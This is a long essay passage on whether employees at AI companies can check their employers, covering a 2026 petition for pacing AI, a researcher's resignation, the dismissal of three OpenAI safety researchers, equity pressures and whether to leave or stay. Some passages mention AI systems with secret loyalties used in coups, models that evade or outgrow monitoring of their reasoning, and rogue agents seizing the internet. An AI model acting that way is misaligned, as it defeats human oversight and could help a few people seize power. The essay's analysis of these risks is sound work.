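The list of signatories had 1,134 names when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy on the first day, and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI accounted for 330 of the names on the first day, and its dismissed researchers later reported 394. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (as thezvi), quotes a rough estimate of the share of each workforce that had signed by the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

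| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The 394 signatures would represent just under 4% of OpenAI's staff, whereas about 90% signed the 2023 letter to bring Altman back. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI was much smaller in 2023, everyone there was following the crisis, and many people in 2026 may never have received the petition. But the 2026 petition didn't threaten a walkout, and an executive who remembered 2023 had no reason to fear one.

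The petition's signatories include Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, as well as Meta's chief AI scientist. With such senior people on the list, it is hard to call the petition pressure on management. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the petition, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development.

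OpenAI and Anthropic quickly endorsed the petition. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when the story was published. The endorsements did not require the companies to do anything, since the petition asked somebody else to act. On the scale for staff disputes they are level 1, an answer, and both companies had already given essentially the same answer.

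Staff could have influenced their leaders before the petition appeared, through the researchers who later signed it. OpenAI helped draft the petition, which is also consistent with a company using its employees' names to support a policy it already wanted. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

Whoever started it, the statement makes it easier for employees to object together next time. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI developer, signed because it helps to establish "common knowledge". Thousands of people may privately worry about the pace of development, but each may think that most colleagues disagree. Once they have all seen the same list of signatories, they know that others share the worry and that those others know it too. However, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly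 a quarter, withheld their names from a text that their own executives had signed. Some may dislike publicity, but it's a bad sign for anyone hoping that staff will put their names to something their executives oppose.

The mild wording was a deliberate compromise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" hide the possibility that AI will kill everyone. Mowshowitz agreed that the text was softer than the facts warranted, but thought that a blunter one would have lost important signatories. The soft wording also makes success hard to judge, because almost any government programme with "pacing" in its title could pass for one.

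OpenAI's staff could have asked a more specific question that month: did the attack on Hugging Face cross the "critical" threshold in the company's own safety policy, and who decided whether it did? Some outside experts told Fortune that it may have. OpenAI has promised to pause development at that level until it has better controls, so a truthful yes would have committed the company to a pause. Nolan reports that OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether the incident met the threshold.

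The petition came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. OpenAI paused some of its model training that summer, but Altman said the breach had forced it to, so the pause is not evidence that the petition influenced the company.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon had signed the petition in July. On 8 September, he resigned from Anthropic and announced he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

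He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He said their safety work couldn't withstand the pressure on it, though he didn't claim it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

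Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Giving up that equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make his estimate of the danger more accurate. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Il Sole 24 Ore recalled that another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had already published a resignation letter in February warning that the world was in danger.

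Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. These statements went further than most leaked memos, and he published them under his own name while still working at Anthropic.

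Hubinger endorsed Coxon's account of the danger, but he believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", whereas Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly. They seem to have disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's researchers should stay. If the researchers leave, a less careful company may reach superintelligence first, but if they stay, they contribute to the race they are worried about. Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. A month later, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged other safety-minded researchers to leave too.

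Anthropic's most prominent statement on the subject after the resignation was Amodei's 12 September essay on his personal website, which called on AI companies to slow down. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months. Altman also supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

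Coxon probably affected when Amodei spoke, and perhaps how strongly, more than what he believed. The four-day gap suggests some influence, but Anthropic had been moving in this direction since June, and Amodei had signed the petition in July. The essay was also long and may have taken more than four days to write. An early draft, or a message from someone who worked on it, would be much better evidence than the dates.

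Coxon wanted a different kind of institution to decide, which may be the right thing to want. But his resignation contained no request that Anthropic could simply grant, such as publishing a test result or delaying a particular model, so there is no clear way to tell whether the company has responded.

### Was Christiano's appointment a response?

OpenAI's Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. The appointment could be read as a concession to worried researchers, since Christiano shares many of their worries. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He writes that companies can do a lot without waiting for a treaty, including slowing development as necessary.

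The timing is evidence against that reading. A board doesn't normally find, vet and appoint a director overnight, and Coxon was leaving Anthropic, not OpenAI. The Foundation's memorandum with California also required it to appoint an outside director that autumn, whether or not Coxon had posted anything.

It is harder to explain why the Foundation chose Christiano. It could have met the requirement by appointing a retired executive with no background in the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers inside OpenAI may have argued for someone with Christiano's expertise, and the petition may have made such a choice more attractive. But Christiano mentions neither Coxon nor the petition in his statement, and no insider appears to have said publicly that staff influenced the choice. For now, the memorandum better explains why the Foundation made an appointment, and the reason for choosing Christiano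 is unknown.

### Washington's reply

The petition was addressed to the US government, but the first politicians to take up its theme were state legislators. In early September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, without waiting for Washington, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Schulman had similarly written when he signed the petition that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily.

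President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he said that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins. The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

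About two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump said that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" the same day. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

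The petition asked for a way to slow every leading developer at once, across borders. External reviews do not do this, because an American company can pass one while training its next model as fast as it likes, though they could be valuable and might one day help to verify a slowdown. The chief executives had also been asking for government help, publicly and privately, so nobody can say how much of even this limited response was due to their employees.

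Anthropic says in its S-1 that it will slow down only alongside the rest of the industry. This is consistent with the petition and with Amodei's essay, neither of which committed the company to slowing down alone. But it does not resolve Coxon's objection that every company was waiting for the others.

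## How the check fails

Employees can fail as a check even at a company that isn't waiting for its rivals, and even if most of them are conscientious and know the risks. The most worried may leave, and those who stay may own a lot of stock or fear for their jobs. Even a united staff represents only itself, and it will lose much of its leverage if AI can do the employees' work.

### The worried leave

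In 2025 a writer on an AI safety forum explained how a company of responsible employees could be irresponsible. In the writer's example, a company can race ahead, at some risk of destroying the world, or slow down, at some risk of going bankrupt. If it cared only about money, it would consider both outcomes equally bad, since it earns nothing after either, and would accept a 5% chance of ending the world to avoid a 10% chance of bankruptcy.

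A company could still race even if every employee would rather it went bankrupt. It might hire people who doubt the danger or are shy about speaking up, and keep those who know most about the danger in a small, isolated team. This can happen without anyone planning it. If managers underfund a team until its members quit, the result is much the same as dismissing them.

The writer offered this as a proof that it could happen, not as a description of any real company. An OpenAI employee who joined the discussion wrote that selective hiring "is very real" because many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI. The employee said that those who do join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Most of them had felt sidelined or unhappy and had not been fired.

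Another participant was astonished that most staff apparently didn't take their leaders' warnings about extinction seriously. The OpenAI employee thought this was pretty normal, since for most people a job is just a job. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year the employee had been there, and new hires from Google and Amazon had brought those companies' cultures.

As a company grows, the share of its staff who are very worried about its work can fall even while their number rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of a company's 1,000 staff are very worried. In a year, a quarter of them leave, along with 5% of everyone else. The company then hires until it has 2,000 staff, and one in ten of the new hires is very worried. It now has 336 very worried employees, but their share has fallen from 30% to 17%. If the staff doubles again the next year, with the same rates of leaving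 and hiring, the share falls to 12%.

Some former OpenAI employees have described being sidelined in this way. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The same thing seems to have happened among executives. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* describes a leadership team rebuilt around selling to businesses, with most of the research-minded executives gone.

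These accounts come from people who were unhappy enough to leave, and senior people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons. Another participant in the 2025 discussion warned that anyone who suspects hidden selection can always suppose it works in some more indirect way, and so never has to admit being wrong.

An employee can guard against that by checking particular cases, such as whether the last five people who objected to something serious are still at the company, and whether managers replaced any who left with people who had similar concerns. An employee can also check a safety team's published work. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board said in 2024 that he would reconsider listing jobs on one OpenAI safety team if its research stopped matching its description.

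The company could slow the drift by having an outsider interview people who leave and report their reasons to the directors. Employees can also stay in touch with former colleagues, who can say things that current staff have learnt not to say.

### Does Anthropic's interview select for independence?

Anthropic tries to select people who will put its mission ahead of its share price. Every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers have suggested questions but no fixed script, which may explain the difference.

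The question seems fairly new. Two former employees said it wasn't previously part of the interview, and posts on Blind, an anonymous website for workers, suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025. A source told Axios that Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

In this scenario, the company's leaders have already chosen the sacrifice, and the candidate only has to accept it. An employee acting as a check has a harder job, because they must press for a sacrifice the leaders don't want. A loyal follower and an independent critic could both truthfully say they would accept the loss, so the question doesn't distinguish between them.

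The question may at least screen out people who care mainly about money, if they answer honestly. One candidate wrote on Blind that they told the interviewer they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. A less candid person would have answered differently. Some applicants to top AI companies spend thousands of dollars on coaching, and Axios has published the question, so anyone can rehearse a reply.

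Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This tests independence better because it is about something the candidate did. Interviewers could make the test sharper by asking when the candidate last opposed a decision made by people they admired.

There is some evidence that Anthropic hires independent people. Several employees publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns after he resigned, which took more nerve than signing a petition that Amodei had also signed. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined in late 2025, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had heard concerns about the company's culture, including groupthink and overconfidence about how far it would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives. He couldn't judge from outside whether the concerns were fair. Staff chosen for their devotion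 to the mission might well be slow to notice the company drifting away from it.

Anthropic could find out by comparing interviewers' notes with the names of employees who later opposed a decision in writing. A candidate can also ask the interviewer who would decide to give up the company's AI ambitions, and on what evidence.

### Stock and share sales

Employees who own stock lose money when their company does something safe but expensive. In April 2026 OpenAI closed a funding round that valued it at $852 billion, according to The Next Web. That is nearly ten times the $86 billion valuation at which employees were about to sell stock when the board removed Altman in 2023. An employee who owned 0.001% of the company in April held about $8.5 million in stock. If OpenAI delayed a model and its value fell by 10%, that employee would lose about $850,000 on paper.

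OpenAI's staff may soon be able to sell shares on a public market. In July, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company is considering a stock offering as early as 2027. The two banking CEOs joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company. In August, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) described a wave of senior departures as OpenAI prepared its leadership for the offering and tried to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

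Employees are probably least reliable as a check in the months before a stock offering, when they expect a large payout that a public dispute over safety could delay or reduce. This financial pressure may ease afterwards. Anthropic's stock now trades publicly, so its employees can sell their shares once any restrictions on selling have ended, and someone who has already sold most of their shares has less to lose by objecting. But employees can also see every day how their company's decisions affect the price of the shares they still own.

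A commenter on Carlsmith's post asked why he was willing to take any equity. Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and might one day conclude that training or releasing it was unsafe. The commenter thought a person in that position should make sure they didn't stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

An Anthropic employee who owns stock replied that it didn't affect his decisions much. He had pledged half of it to charity, and when he argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money, he didn't notice his own wealth influencing him. He said he would want Anthropic to do well commercially even if he owned no stock, because many of his colleagues plan to donate to causes he cares about. He thought living in Berkeley or San Francisco shaped people's views far more than equity did.

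Another commenter answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. That seems right, and it applies to charitable motives as well as selfish ones. Amodei has repeatedly promised to give away 80% of his wealth, but a donor also has reasons to want a high share price. If outsiders could see the employee's record of arguing for costly measures, it would be better evidence than his sense of his own motives.

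As a precaution, Carlsmith keeps his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave, or see the stock lose its value. A company could go further and pay only cash to the people who judge whether a model is safe to release. Employees can also watch for when someone in an argument about safety brings up the next share sale, or suggests waiting until after it to raise the concern. Before arguing against a delay, they could work out what it would cost them personally.

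### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company later said they had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what any of them did.

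The researchers say that OpenAI gave them three different explanations.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked the company's intellectual property | He never shared any, and removed sensitive details from material before passing it on |
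| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI told him this only orally and without details. All three also denied being the source of a September news story about OpenAI's newest models becoming harder to monitor. They said the story had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a leaked board memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

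Wang's account would be the easiest to check, since her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive should both have dates. Korbak's account depends on what the rules were, and he and his co-authors wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along. METR knows what Korbak sent it, but declined to comment to NPR.

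It is unclear whether OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for speaking out, which all of them had done in the weeks before. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Other OpenAI researchers had also criticised the company in public, so outspokenness alone doesn't explain why it chose these three.

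Korbak and Balesni also had unusually close contact with outsiders, and both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. This is consistent with both sides' accounts. People who handle a lot of sensitive information have more chances to break the rules about it, and a company might resent employees who helped outsiders understand its worst incident. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence which explanation is right.

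Little is known about how the dismissals affected colleagues. The three wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". They were no longer there to see this themselves, though they may have heard it from friends inside. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported a continuing debate inside the company, so at least some people were still talking. No one has published a survey or a count of safety reports from before and after the dismissals.

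In a memo to staff on 7 October, an OpenAI research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November it chose METR as one of its on-site assessors. That choice does not show whether OpenAI's staff now speak to METR as freely as Korbak did.

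The dismissals could silence colleagues even if they didn't believe the researchers' account, and even if every dismissal was justified. Employees who can't tell what is forbidden will avoid anything close to it, and OpenAI had just dismissed three people in important jobs for crossing a line it wouldn't describe.

In 2024, OpenAI similarly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on its superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, another researcher, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI found the supposed leak by going through all his communications. It also objected to his policy conversations with outsiders, which he said were normal at the company. Several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal, according to thezvi's *OpenAI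 #8*.

The OpenAI employee in the 2025 discussion thought Aschenbrenner was the only person who had arguably lost his job there for acting on beliefs about extinction, and called the circumstances complicated. Others had acted on such beliefs just as much and kept their jobs. So before October 2026, OpenAI probably lost many more worried employees to frustration than to dismissal.

In both years employees relied on unwritten norms about talking to outsiders, and the company later judged them by stricter standards. Written rules would help, and the three researchers asked for them. OpenAI could also give its reasons for a dismissal in writing, and have a director outside management review any dismissal of someone who works on safety. Until then, employees can ask for written permission before sharing anything with an evaluator, and insist that the company remove access they no longer need.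 The reporting laws protect only some kinds of warning, and might not cover an informal conversation with METR.

Fear can be hard to see from inside a company because it mostly shows in what people stop doing. Colleagues may start phoning about things they used to write down, or ask a lawyer before answering an evaluator's routine question. If an internal channel receives fewer reports, the company may have fixed its problems, or people may have stopped reporting them.

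### Whom employees speak for

Even if none of this happens and a company's researchers press their case fearlessly and win, it is unclear why they should be the ones to decide. Curi describes a small group of scientists, some of them among the highest paid in the world, whose approval AI companies may need for any deal with the government or with one another. Nobody outside the companies chose these scientists or can remove them. They may not speak for their colleagues either. Only about 3% of OpenAI's staff had signed the petition on pacing AI by the end of its first day.

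Sources told Curi that policymakers in Washington also find AI companies frustrating to deal with, because the companies oppose a proposal for regulation at one point and support it at another. A legislator who drafts a bill with a company's policy staff may later find that its researchers have persuaded the company to change its position. But executives also change position for commercial reasons, and can find it convenient to blame their scientists.

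The usual reply is that employees know more than outsiders, and they often do. "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else," Korbak and his co-authors wrote. That is a good reason for governments and the public to hear from them, but expertise about a risk doesn't settle who should accept it. A researcher who has measured how often a model evades its monitors knows that number better than any legislator, yet whether the benefits justify the danger is as much a question for the people who would be harmed as for the researcher.

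Carlsmith, a researcher, thinks no private company should be in a position to impose a risk of extinction on everyone alive. That objection would also apply to a company governed by its own scientists, because it would still be private.

The objection is much weaker when employees ask for changes that let other people decide. Publishing a test result, admitting an outside evaluator or ending opposition to a bill gives outsiders information or power, whereas adopting the researchers' own view of which military contracts are acceptable mostly moves power from executives to researchers. That can still be worth doing, particularly if the government is the customer and the people at risk have no say in the contract, but it needs a better justification than the researchers' expertise.

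In November 2023, OpenAI's staff claimed to be acting for the company's mission of benefiting humanity, but nobody consulted the wider public. Before signing a petition, an employee could ask who outside the company has seen it and whether any of the people it is meant to protect would object.

### When AI can do the work

Employees' leverage depends on the company needing them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a more general version of this argument in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. People who seize power by force have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Once AI systems can do that work, a small group could seize power without the people who might have refused.

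"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" warns about AI systems built to be loyal to a few leaders, systems with undetectable secret loyalties, and leaders with exclusive access to the most powerful models. Ignoring an employee petition is far less serious than a coup, but AI makes both easier by letting leaders do without people who might refuse to cooperate. If the 70 or so employees who didn't sign OpenAI's November 2023 letter could have run the company with a large number of AI agents, the directors might have rejected the others' demands despite their threat to quit.

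That may not be far off, if OpenAI's 18-month forecast for fully automating AI research is right. Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. OpenAI has reason to sound optimistic because investors like to hear that progress will be fast, but Christiano sits on the committee that can block its releases and thinks this prospect is dangerous.

AI companies haven't reached that point yet. AI models already write much of these companies' code, but in October 2026 Curi still found the best researchers in very short supply. An executive who expected AI to do their work within a few months would have little reason to pay them so much.

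Partial automation may strengthen a few people's position for a while. If AI does nine-tenths of a project, the project still stops when the people who do the rest refuse, and there are fewer of them to replace or persuade. Ordinary engineers would lose leverage first and the people who decide which experiments to run would lose it last, so petitions would lose force before individual threats to resign did.

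Employees would lose knowledge as well as leverage if AI agents did more of their work. A person who runs a safety test sees the result, but may see only a summary when an AI agent runs a thousand tests. People can check such agents partly by reading their written reasoning, and the three dismissed researchers warned that this is getting harder with the newest models. They asked OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that would make it even harder.

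Full automation might also leave too little time for employees to object. Christiano thinks AI research could advance further in the six months after full automation than it has since 2017, when researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Earlier in 2026, Google DeepMind's policy staff told Turner that it would take months just to evaluate his proposal on military contracts. With fully automated research, a company could train several generations of models in that time.

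Employees can gauge how much leverage they have left by asking what would happen if their team stopped work for a month. If training would once have stopped but would now only slow down a little, they should try to get what they want soon, and ask for things that will last after their leverage has gone. Once the people who demanded a policy are no longer needed, an executive can drop it more easily than a contract with an outside evaluator or a condition that an attorney general enforces.

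AI systems might take over some of the refusing too. Davidson and his co-authors recommended that companies train AI systems not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and audit them for hidden loyalties. Part of Carlsmith's job at Anthropic is to help decide what Claude should do when someone gives it a harmful instruction. But the company that trains a model also decides what it will refuse and can change that in the next version, whereas employees form their consciences outside the company.

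### Leave or stay

If the last few problems are as bad as they look, why would anyone who prioritises safety ignore Bengio's October 2026 call to leave the leading AI companies?

Carlsmith gave one of the fullest answers when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for Anthropic. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try. The only justification he accepts for trying is that someone else would do it anyway.

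He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, show the rest of the industry how to work carefully, and support regulation with a credibility that outsiders lack. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison may mislead, because it also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

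He also doesn't think the company's overall effect settles what one person should do. Someone who joins a harmful institution will normally add to the harm, but a particular job can reduce it. He knows people who work on safety at companies he trusts less than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

Several of the arguments for leaving still hold after his replies, and he concedes some of them. Safety researchers are already concentrated at Anthropic, and he accepts that he is making this worse. His presence may lead people to trust the company more than they should. His views may drift towards his colleagues'. He is wary of any case for joining that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

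Participants in the 2025 discussion noted that people at many AI companies believe their employer would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. They can't all be right, but those who are wrong have the same reasons for staying as those who are right, and no single employee can see this problem by looking only at their own company.

Leaving can also make a person easier to believe. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's team on preparing for AGI until he left the company in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote that warnings about AI from people in the industry are often dismissed as hype, and that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). Carlsmith tried to avoid such limits by agreeing terms before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write about anything else as long as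 he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If the arrangement fails, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

Whether an employee should leave depends heavily on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, where a good researcher makes the next model more capable whatever he believes about it. Bengio's advice to leave looks right for people in that position, except for the very few whose threat to leave could change a decision, who should make that threat before they go. When a safety tester leaves, the company can race almost as fast but is much less able to notice danger. If all the testers quit together, the public would get a very strong warning, but the companies would go on training models with fewer worried people watching.

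Staying makes sense for a tester only while they can report a bad result to someone with the power to stop a release, and can tell outside evaluators the truth. Korbak and Balesni believed they could do both until the day OpenAI dismissed them. A colleague who now avoids METR's calls for fear of being dismissed too has lost most of the reason to stay, however good the work is.
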